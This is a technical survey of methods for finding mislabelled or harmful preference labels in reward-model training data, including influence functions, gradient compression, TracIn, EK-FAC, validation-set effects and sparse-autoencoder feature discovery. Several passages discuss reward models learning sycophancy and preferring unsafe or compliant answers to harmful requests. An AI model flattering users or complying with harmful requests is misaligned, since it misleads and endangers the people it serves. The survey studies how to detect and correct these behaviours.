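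Koh and Liang use the fact that a computer can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers in about the time it takes to calculate a gradient, without ever storing the Hessian. They look for s = H⁻¹∇V, the part of the formula that is the same for every label. Conjugate gradients, a standard optimisation method, starts from a guess t and improves it step by step until it minimises

½tᵀHt − ∇Vᵀt

This expression is lowest at exactly H⁻¹∇V. In the example with nine wins out of ten, that point is −0.625, and the dissenting label's score is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, as before. Once the developer has s, scoring a label takes only its gradient and one multiplication. Finding s is slow on large datasets because every step goes through all the training examples, so Koh and Liang also tried a version that samples one example at a time.

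In a neural network, some directions have zero or negative curvature, so the Hessian has no usable inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) applied conjugate gradients to a reward model with a billion parameters, but calculated influence only for the 1.2 million parameters in its LoRA weights. Even so, they had to cut the dataset to about 8,500 pairs of very short summaries and discard the posts that the summaries described. They compared the results with gradient similarity, a score that takes less computation because it multiplies the two gradients and leaves out the Hessian.

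Removing the 10% of labels with the most harmful influence scores raised the retrained model's accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Removing the labels that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful did about as well as removing labels at random. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful labels. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful left the reward model no better than chance, while removing the 30% that influence ranked as most helpful left it about 56% accurate. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mainly around harmful labels. The evidence is weak, because the two methods identified largely the same labels as worst and the test set had only 1,000 pairs.

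### DataInf and gradient compression

A method called DataInf, which *DataInf* (2023) presents as well suited to LoRA, replaces the search with a direct formula. If v is one label's gradient, the average of vvᵀ over all the labels is a common stand-in for the Hessian. Inverting that average is hard, but inverting one label's contribution is easy. DataInf inverts each contribution separately and then averages the inverses:

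H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) × Σ [I − vvᵀ/(λ + vᵀv)]

The symbol Σ means a sum over all n labels, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. The calculation reduces to multiplying pairs of gradients.

DataInf averages inverses instead of inverting the average, which gives a different result. In the example, with λ = 0.1, the correct damped inverse is 1/0.26, or 3.85, but DataInf gives 5.98. With a single parameter, this inflates every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. With millions of parameters, the error can vary between directions, which can change the ranking of labels. Min and colleagues note that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. The actual error is unknown for large models because the exact calculation takes too much compute.

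DataInf also needs every label's gradient. One gradient from Min and colleagues' reward model takes up 160 megabytes, so 100,000 would fill about 16 terabytes. Without that much storage, the computer has to calculate each gradient at least twice. Min and colleagues compress the gradients instead. They shuffle the 42 million entries of every gradient in the same way, multiply each entry by +1 or −1 in a fixed random pattern, divide the list into 65,536 equal bins, and add up the entries in each bin. The errors this introduces tend to cancel, so multiplying two compressed gradients gives nearly the same result as multiplying the originals. Each gradient shrinks to 256 kilobytes, and all 100,000 fit in about 24 gigabytes.

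For 100,000 labels, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and scoring took 92 seconds, while DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. In the sycophancy experiment, the scores with and without compression had a correlation of 0.93. Compression saves more time for a developer who wants to try several validation sets, because the compressed training gradients can be reused. Judging by the time for the training labels, each new validation label should add only about 0.4 seconds.

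### TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the model through training. When training takes a small step on one label, the validation loss changes by about −η∇V·∇L, where η is the size of the step and the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation as before. Adding up these changes each time training uses the label gives its total effect. Since recording every step would be too expensive, TracIn uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can restrict the calculation to selected layers:

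TracIn score = Σ η∇V·∇L, summed over the checkpoints

A positive score here marks a helpful label, the reverse of Min and colleagues' convention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. The underlying theory also assumes that training handles one example at a time with the simplest possible update rule. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic because such training would be far too slow.

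TracIn can score the same labels quite differently from the influence function. In the list example, suppose the validation set has nine wins and there are two equally weighted checkpoints, one at the start of training (θ = 0) and one at the end (θ = 1.386). At the start, every label moves θ by the same amount, so a dissenting label scores −0.20 and an agreeing one +0.20. At the end, the scores are −0.08 and +0.02. The totals are −0.28 and +0.22, so dissent counts only about 1.3 times as much as agreement, compared with four times under the influence function. The ratio is smaller because TracIn includes what agreeing labels contributed while the model was learning the preference, whereas the influence function measures only the effect of adding or removing one label after the model has learned it.

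Another method, TRAK, approximates the trained model's output as a linear function of its parameters. This turns a deep network into something close to logistic regression, for which influence estimates work well. *TRAK* (2023) reports tests on image classifiers and on language models such as BERT, and states that the method depends on how accurate the linear approximation is.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps a compact approximation of the Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers and represents each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, then corrects their scale. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have two million in total. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023)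 used EK-FAC to extend influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters for the first time.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports computing times for a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters. EK-FAC took 1.17 hours to prepare and then 3.6 seconds to score. Using only the feed-forward layers, which hold three-quarters of the parameters, cut scoring to 2.6 seconds but lowered the accuracy measure from 0.61 to 0.52. Another method, Arnoldi, took about 120 times as long to score and gave poor estimates.

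### Shapley values and actual retraining

A label's data Shapley value, a measure that comes from the theory of dividing a group's earnings fairly, is the average change the label makes when it joins a smaller set of labels, taken over every order in which the labels could be added. This measures more than the effect of removing the label from the full dataset. If two labels are exact duplicates, for example, removing either may change almost nothing, so both would look worthless in a removal test, but Shapley values split the credit between them. The exact calculation requires a model for every possible subset, which is more than a quadrillion models for just 50 distinct labels, so in practice everyone approximates it. Koh and colleagues note that influence functions are one way to do so. Retraining with and without a batch is the most direct test of whether to keep it, since this doesn't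 approximate the loss. But retraining is practical only for a few candidate groups, and a single pair of runs may differ by chance.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

Koh and Liang checked their method by comparing its estimates with the results of removing examples and retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, which had not finished training, their correlation across the 100 most influential images was 0.86.

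Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success didn't extend to many other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because a network for it can be small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. They attribute this partly to greater curvature in deeper networks, which makes extrapolating from an infinitesimal change to a whole example less reliable. The estimates' accuracy also varied with the test example. On ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, even the retraining results were noisy, so there was no reliable standard to compare the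 estimates against.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are fairly accurate but don't measure the effect of retraining from scratch. They traced the mismatch to five sources. Three of them account for most of it:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, and a neural network can settle into many different solutions. Influence describes a small change around the solution it has already reached.
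- Damping works like a penalty for moving away from the current parameters, and retraining has no such penalty.
- Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. Retraining without one label then also gives the model more practice on all the others, which can change it more than the removal does.

The remaining two errors come from the straight-line extrapolation and from solving for the inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues found these at least ten times smaller in most of their networks. They conclude that influence functions approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function, the effect of removing a label while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were. They consider this good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples.

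The reply doesn't fully account for Basu and colleagues' results. In the Iris experiment, they trained the network until it converged and began retraining from its fitted parameters, so neither a fresh start nor unfinished training explains the fall from 0.97 to 0.508. Damping may explain it, because they needed damping only for the network without weight decay. The alternative is extrapolation error, which they blame. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined both the experiments and the metrics used to judge them.

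A developer planning to train a new model on the cleaned labels needs to know how that model will turn out, but even an accurate influence score describes a small adjustment to the old one. Matlin and colleagues similarly treat removing data, reweighting it and replacing a whole mixture as separate questions, so an answer to one doesn't settle the others. The safest approach is therefore to use the scores to shortlist candidates and then retrain on those that matter most. The choice of pilot model can also reduce the problem. Koh and Liang note that freezing all but the last layer of a network makes training it equivalent to logistic regression. A reward model built that way, with weight decay, would suit influence functions much better, though it might miss patterns that a fully trained one would learn.

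### From a small model to a large one

There is encouraging evidence that a small pilot model's results carry over to a large one at the level of whole datasets. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, trained on the same range of data mixtures. Although the small models used 175 times less computing power, their test losses rose and fell with those of the large models as the mixture changed. The strength of this correlation depended on the test and on the size of the small model.

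This supports using a pilot to compare one vendor's data with another's. It gives much weaker support for ranking single labels, because a mixture's effect is averaged over many examples, unlike a single label's. "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions", the 2023 EK-FAC study, found that influence patterns varied significantly with model size, and says it is unclear how far its conclusions apply to the larger model behind Anthropic's assistant.

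The toxicity experiment that Matlin and colleagues describe comes closer to the level of individual labels. Coalson and colleagues used a model with 160 million parameters to choose which words and word fragments to penalise, and the same choices reduced toxicity in models with up to a billion parameters. But they trained all the models on the same collection of text, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work on new data.

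None of these experiments used preference labels. Min and colleagues scored their labels on a reward model with eight billion parameters and caution that the estimation error may increase in larger models. A developer could test directly whether scores transfer between model sizes by scoring one batch of preference labels on reward models of several sizes, removing the labels scored as most harmful on the smallest model, and retraining the largest without them.

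## How well does influence pick out bad labels in real preference data?

Even an accurate influence score may be a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Testing this requires labels that are known to be wrong, so Min and colleagues planted some in a real dataset.

### Planted labels

They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF in which raters judged helpfulness. To imitate raters who always pick the longer answer, they went through a fifth of the comparisons and reversed the label wherever the rater had chosen the shorter answer. This changed 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total.

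For sycophancy, they took another 15,000 comparisons and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, score every answer from 1 to 5 for flattery and one-sided agreement with the user. They then reversed the 4.17% of labels where the rater had chosen the less sycophantic answer and the scores differed by less than 1.5 points. The scores are rough. They correlated at 0.56 with the ratings of two researchers, whose own ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other.

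Min and colleagues then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B, and scored every label against a validation set chosen to expose the bias. The length set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the rater had preferred the shorter answer, and the sycophancy set contained 171 in which the preferred answer was the less sycophantic one.

The results are reported as AUC, the area under the curve, which *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) defines as the probability that a mislabelled example scores higher than a clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every mislabelled example above every clean one gives 1.

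| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation set (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The two distance methods compare the reward model's internal activations. Min and colleagues reported each method at the layer that gave it the best AUC, which makes influence's lead over them more convincing.

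For length, a better baseline than the four rival detectors is a simple rule that flags every label favouring the longer answer. Reversing all the labels that favoured the shorter answer in a fifth of the data changed 6.56% of the total, so about a third of the original labels favoured the shorter answer. The rule would therefore catch all the planted labels but also flag about 72% of the others, giving an AUC of about 0.64, higher than any of the four rivals. Influence reaches 0.80, so it must be a method that also distinguishes many planted labels from genuine votes for a longer answer.

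A developer still has to choose a cutoff between suspect and clean labels, because the AUC doesn't provide one. To catch 80% of the planted labels, the developer would also have to flag about a third of the untouched labels in the length experiment and about half in the sycophancy experiment.

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer in each pair was more helpful, after showing them three worked examples. At the same false-alarm rate, influence caught 5.3% more of the planted length labels than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, it caught 14.8% more than GPT-4o and 11.9% more than Gemini. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. However, influence had an advantage because the researchers selected its validation set by the same property they used to plant the labels. Both judges also date from 2024, so the narrow lead over GPT-4o on length may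 not hold against newer models.

### Labels from real raters

Planted labels all have the same fault, unlike real mistakes, so Min and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original labels restored. They took the 100 labels with the most harmful influence scores and 100 chosen at random. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, then judged which answer in each pair was more helpful without knowing the original rater's choice.

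| Labels examined | Judged wrong | Judged right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: 100 at random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This would save reviewers a lot of work. They would need to read about 360 comparisons at random, instead of 100, to find 47 wrong labels. The saving is smaller for sycophancy, where finding 55 wrong labels at random would take about 170 comparisons.

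Some of the suspect labels are plainly mistakes. When one user asked whom to call when locked out of a car, the rater chose an answer that recommended an app for getting a jump-start over one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. Other labels may reflect the rater's taste. One user asked whether it was still appropriate to say "God bless", then added that it was a good sentiment. The rater preferred a reply that agreed warmly to one that discussed what religious people might like to hear. Min and colleagues present this as an example of sycophancy, but a sincere rater could easily find the warmer reply more helpful.

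"Wrong" in this survey means that the new judges disagreed with the original rater, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may vary with a person's idea of what is helpful. Estimates of the error rate vary widely. The rate was 13% and 33% in the two random samples, which came from different parts of HH-RLHF, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimated almost 39% for the whole dataset.

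### Who chooses the validation set

When Min and colleagues replaced the length validation set with comparisons in which the rater had preferred the longer answer, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly as far below chance as the first result was above it. The planted labels now tended to rank among the most helpful, although neither the labels nor the reward model had changed. The scores in the earlier numbered-list example changed sign in the same way.

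The validation set doesn't need to be large. The AUC stopped improving after about 50 examples in the length experiment and about 100 in the sycophancy experiment. A few experts could label that many in a day or two.

The validation examples need to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues also scored the HH-RLHF labels against 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, another public dataset, again choosing ones in which the better answer was shorter. The AUC fell to 0.620. HH-RLHF consists mostly of simple questions, such as how to travel from New York to Boston, whereas HelpSteer2's prompts range from a bare "c#" to long lists of instructions. A newer model also wrote HelpSteer2's answers. Min and colleagues point out that influence still beat some of the baselines, but it did only slightly better than the reward model's confidence in each label, which reached 0.616 and needs no validation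 set.

They also simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both use the same ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weight them differently. For example, Alice penalises verbosity, while Bob rewards it. At first, Bob's labels match the ones Alice would give about 73% of the time. The researchers used influence to divide his labels into a helpful half and a harmful half, judged against Alice's labels, and fitted new weights that separated the two. This raised agreement by 15.8%.

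Alice is the expert only because the researchers chose to treat her as one. If they had used Bob's labels as the validation set, the same procedure would have moved Alice towards his preference for long answers. Whoever chooses the validation set decides what counts as a bad label, so a high AUC shows only that influence can be used to apply that standard to thousands of other labels.

### Does correcting the labels improve the model?

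Min and colleagues reversed the most suspect labels in the falsified length dataset and trained new reward models. Their accuracy on the two kinds of validation comparison was as follows:

| Training labels | Rater preferred shorter answer | Rater preferred longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| With 984 planted labels | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| After reversing the 984 most suspect | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| After reversing the 1,476 most suspect | 64.1% | 38.1% |
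| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Reversing 1,476 labels gave higher accuracy on the comparisons in the first column than the original data did. Min and colleagues suggest that this also corrected length bias that was in HH-RLHF from the start. Their selection method could also explain the gain. They chose which labels to reverse by their effect on the same comparisons used to test the result, so some improvement there was almost guaranteed. Accuracy in the second column fell below that of the original labels.

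The two columns together cover 6,121 comparisons. Each of the four reward models is right on 47% to 49% of them, which is no better than guessing. Reversing 1,476 labels made the model choose the shorter answer about 63% of the time instead of 53%, but barely improved its accuracy.

The sycophancy results are better. Reversing 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 56% to 72% where the rater preferred the less sycophantic answer, and lowered it from 74% to 68% where the rater preferred the more sycophantic one. Overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%, slightly above the 68% reached with the original labels. But this test had only 321 comparisons, and more than half of them were also used to select which labels to reverse.

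In their study of TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias scored the training labels against 100 validation pairs and tested the retrained reward model on 1,000 separate pairs. Removing the most harmful tenth of the labels raised accuracy by 1.5%, well within the margin of error of about three percentage points on each accuracy figure. Still, they could remove 15% of the labels without losing accuracy, which suggests that the removed labels had contributed little.

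Gradient similarity did no better than random removal at finding harmful labels. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that this is because it can show that a label conflicts with the validation set, but not how surprising that conflict is given the rest of the training data.

Training the reward model without the original posts made bad labels unusually hard to identify. A rater who had read the post might rightly prefer a clumsy but accurate summary to an elegant one that got the facts wrong. Without the post, that label would look like a mistake.

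### Why very high scores can mislead

If harmful labels are hard to remove safely, a developer could instead keep only the labels that look most helpful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that this can backfire. They used DPO to train two small language models on 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4's scores. They then scored each comparison against 3,000 validation pairs, with a high score marking a helpful label, the opposite of Min and colleagues' convention. Finally, they divided the training data into thirds by score, continued training on each third separately, and tracked the results on 300 test pairs.

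Training on the lowest third made the models worse, as expected. Training on the middle third improved them steadily. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers kept growing.

The average loss and the average gap can both rise if a few gaps grow large while many others turn slightly negative. Suppose a model has a gap of 1 on each of ten test pairs, for an average loss of 0.31. Further training raises two of the gaps to 11 and lowers the other eight to −0.5. The average gap rises to 1.8, but the average loss also rises, to 0.78, because widening a gap that is already large hardly reduces the loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the highest-scoring labels had made the models fit a narrow group of comparisons at the expense of the rest.

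They blame the validation set, which represents people's preferences imperfectly. If a share η of it is corrupt, each training label's score contains an error with variance η²σ²‖g‖², where σ² measures the noise in the validation gradients and ‖g‖ is the size of the label's gradient. Labels with large gradients therefore get the largest errors, and some of them reach the top of the ranking by chance.

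Their remedy, the truncated influence function, keeps a label only if its score lies between two thresholds:

keep the label if δ_small < influence < δ_large

The thresholds are percentiles, so the rule discards both ends of the ranking. The argument about errors explains why the ends are unreliable, but doesn't prove that the middle is good. The middle includes comparisons the model has already learned, whose gradients are close to zero. Zhang and colleagues left out the Hessian, so what they call influence is gradient similarity. It is not known whether the full calculation would overrate the same labels.

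For larger models they replaced the exact scores with a much faster approximation. It compares a label's loss before and after training on the validation set, checks how strongly the model already prefers the chosen answer, and keeps labels that fall in the middle range on both measures. They then trained models on the selected labels and had another language model compare the answers with those from before preference training. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 test prompts, the trained models won this often:

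| Training labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% selected by a separate reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% from the middle range | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Only the 36% outside it | 61.2% | 58.3% |

This is the best evidence that selecting labels by something like influence can improve a model, although no people judged the answers and Zhang and colleagues tuned the thresholds. In the last row, models trained only on the discarded labels still beat their starting points more than half the time, which is a reason not to call those labels bad.

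Errors in the validation set did less damage here than in Min and colleagues' experiment. After Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the validation labels at random, Llama still won 80.4% of its comparisons, slightly more than when it was trained on all the data. Random reversals partly cancel out, so the validation set still steers the results weakly in the right direction. Min and colleagues' set of long answers had no such random errors, but its labels all skewed the results in the wrong direction.

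### One label, several models

Zhang and colleagues found that the middle range contains different labels for different models. Models from the same family, such as Pythia, shared more of their selected labels than models from different families did. A fixed selection can therefore help one model and harm another. On Vicuna-Bench, selecting labels by GPT-4's scores raised Llama's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so these figures are imprecise.

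This weakens the case for deleting labels based on a pilot model. A label that contradicts what the pilot has learned may be one the full-sized model needs, particularly if the two models come from different families. At a minimum, the developer should use a pilot from the same family and keep the excluded labels in case the next model can use them.

### Ordering a review or deleting automatically

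The case for using influence to decide which labels people review first is fairly strong. A reviewer who starts with the most suspect labels finds errors up to three or four times as fast as one who reads labels at random, and can keep the good ones. Automatic deletion would have removed all 100 of the most suspect length labels, including the 53 that people judged right or tied.

Other cleaning methods may work as well as influence. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods by retraining models on the cleaned data, though none of the methods used influence. On HH-RLHF, removing the labels that a majority of six ready-made reward models disputed raised the average score of the trained model's answers from 6.0 to 7.3. On a safety dataset, the same rule raised the average from 6.3 to 8.5, but removing only the labels that all six disputed lowered it to 3.3. Even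 a rule that seems more cautious can do harm, so a developer should test any rule by retraining before adopting it.

Deletion works best when a small part of the data causes most of the unwanted behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri looked for the labels that had taught a model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a distraction. Their method ranks labels by comparing each one with the change in the model's internal activations during DPO. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked labels eliminated 63% of the behaviour. Among the other rankings they tried, a gradient-based influence estimate and a language model's toxicity ratings both did better than their method when the researchers removed the fewest labels.

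*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same method failed on sycophancy, even after 60,000 labels were removed. The method may have ranked the wrong labels, but the paper interprets the failure as a sign that the sycophancy was spread thinly across the data, in which case no single label would have stood out enough to justify removing it.

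## How are harmful groups of labels found before training?

A group of labels is often easier to judge than a single one. Suppose a thousand labels favour an answer that helps with an illegal request over one that refuses. Each label may have an innocent explanation, since the refusal could have been rude or the request a joke. A reviewer who sees all thousand under the description "prefers answers that comply with illegal requests" can decide once whether the model should learn this preference. However, that decision applies to every label in the group, including the correct ones.

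### Comparing a source with a reference set

The simplest way to check a source is to have its raters judge pairs of answers that a trusted panel has already judged, then compare the choices. If the two groups judged different pairs, a difference in prompts could look like a difference in taste, as may have happened with the two vendors behind HelpSteer3.

Suppose a new vendor's raters and the panel both judge 400 pairs in which one answer is clearly longer. The panel picks the longer answer in 208 pairs (52%) and the vendor's raters pick it in 244 (61%), a gap of 9 percentage points. The two groups agree on 300 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 100. In 68 of those only the vendor's raters chose the longer answer, and in 32 only the panel did. The gap is (68 − 32)/400 = 0.09, and its standard error is:

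√(68 + 32 − (68 − 32)²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.025

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 4 to 14 points. The vendor's raters almost certainly like long answers more than the panel does, though the test can't show which group's preference is better.

A single rater who has judged only 20 of the pairs might disagree with the panel on five, the same rate as the vendor. If this rater has no leaning, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Chance alone will still split the five disagreements 4–1 or 5–0 in three cases out of eight, which produces a gap of 15 or 25 points. A developer who sorts sources by the size of the gap will therefore find many of the smallest sources at the top. A significance test can't show that this rater has a leaning, because even a 5–0 split happens by chance one time in 16, too often to meet the usual 5% standard. With only 20 labels, the developer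 can't rule out a leaning either.

Testing many sources causes false alarms too. If a developer tests 6,400 raters at the 5% level and none of them is biased, about 320 will still fail. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 6,400 raters, a gap must then reach about 4.5 standard errors instead of two, and few raters will have judged enough shared pairs for a real bias to reach that threshold. Pooling raters by vendor gives larger samples, but a good vendor's average can hide one bad rater.

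Win rates also miss differences in how strongly raters feel. Suppose the panel calls the first answer clearly better in 40% of pairs, the second clearly better in 40%, and the remaining 20% nearly tied, while a new source gives 20%, 20% and 60%. Neither group favours one answer overall, but the panel reports a clear preference twice as often. This difference can be measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares: (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. This means 40% of the source's labels would have to change category to match the panel's shares.

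A distance can't be negative, so random variation tends to inflate it. On a seven-point scale with all ratings equally common, 20 labels from a source identical to the panel would be on average about 0.22 from the panel's true shares. With 2,000 labels, the average would be about 0.02. The developer can estimate the distance expected by chance by shuffling the source names among the labels many times and recalculating the distance each time.

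These comparisons show that a source differs, but the developer has to guess which property of the answers to compare. Researchers have found preferences that nobody would have thought to test for.

### Finding features nobody listed

Movva and colleagues' method, outlined earlier, avoids the guesswork. It subtracts embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model produces to represent the meaning of a text. They leave out the prompt because including it didn't help them predict the raters' choices, perhaps because an answer usually reveals the question.

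People can't read 1,536 differences, so the next step is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input into a short list of features and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. The list has 32 features, of which about four are active for an average pair. With so few features, the network rebuilds its input best when each one represents a difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of the quality it represents and negative if the second does. Adding more features mostly produced near-duplicates.

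Because this step doesn't use the labels, it also shows what a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair share a quality, no number of labels will show whether raters like it. Raters for two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions, but the datasets measure different things. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style and in whether they engage with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers meant to express diverse values, and these differ mainly in content.

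GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describing the difference in a phrase. Language models can produce a plausible phrase for almost anything, so a second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the second model's judgements match the feature's values significantly better than chance, after a Bonferroni correction.

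Finally, they bring in the labels and fit a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Without ℓ, any quality common in long answers would seem popular merely because raters like long answers. To convert β into a change in win rate, Movva and colleagues take the predicted chance that the first answer wins when it has more of the feature and subtract its chance of winning when the second answer has more, with the length difference held constant. They also shuffle the order of the answers, so a change of −31 points for refusals means that a refusal wins roughly 35 out of 100 comparisons against an equally long answer that doesn't refuse.

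The short list of features captures much of what raters respond to. A regression on all the features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same labels. The results varied widely between datasets. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

Some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while a third matched at least one of four inactive features.

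### What raters rewarded

The features below are a small selection from four of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions and role-play | −14 | 9% |
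| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |

LMArena's voters and HH-RLHF's raters both mark down answers that deflect, so they disagree about refusals mainly when the request is violent or illegal.

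To test the effect of acting on the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which it was strongest, reversed the labels so that the refusal won, and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was far below chance before the change because the original votes had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other sections, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

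The votes came from two LMArena releases with about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering, so 1,000 is probably a small share of the training data. The size of the effect is consistent with the earlier arithmetic for one-sided labels. The same reversals also changed LMArena's ranking. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to pass Gemini 1.5 Pro.

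This is good evidence that the slice mattered, but weaker evidence that reversing it produces a safe model. The corrected reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and Movva and colleagues didn't use it to train a language model. Some labels in the slice also aren't clearly wrong. One of the strongest examples is a request for an interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash, who hints that she ate the other passengers. The voter preferred the black comedy to a refusal, which is a defensible choice. The accuracy figures can't settle the ethical question of whether a developer may overrule a sincere preference like this.

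The features are also only correlated with the raters' choices, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a feature caused those choices. In the sustainability result, for example, hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest, more simply, that sustainability had nothing to do with the question. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. A reviewer who read only the feature's description might have discarded sensible labels.

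The labels could still do harm, because a model can learn a correlation even if it isn't causal. A reward model trained on them might penalize responses that mention sustainability even when the user asks about it. The remedy would be to add pairs where the topic is relevant, since deleting the existing votes would also remove correct training signal about staying on topic.

An average can also hide disagreement between raters. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, more than any other feature does. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters prefer prose.

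### Working backwards to a list of principles

In constitutional AI, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to label answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the process and looks for the principles that best explain existing labels. A language model reads one labelled pair of answers at a time and proposes rules that would account for the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and has a language model apply each remaining rule to the labelled pairs. Each rule is scored by the number of labels it reproduces minus the number it gets wrong, and the highest-scoring rules form the constitution.

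To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate rules, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and applied those to about 13,000 labels. A rule favouring overly long answers matched 57% of the labels to which it applied in LMArena and 58% in PRISM. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the labels to which it applied in PRISM but only 41% in LMArena. The method can work with very little data, but it is then easy to read too much into the results. They used it to explain why people from two regions had unusual opinions of particular models, though they had only 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, too few to set any aside for testing.

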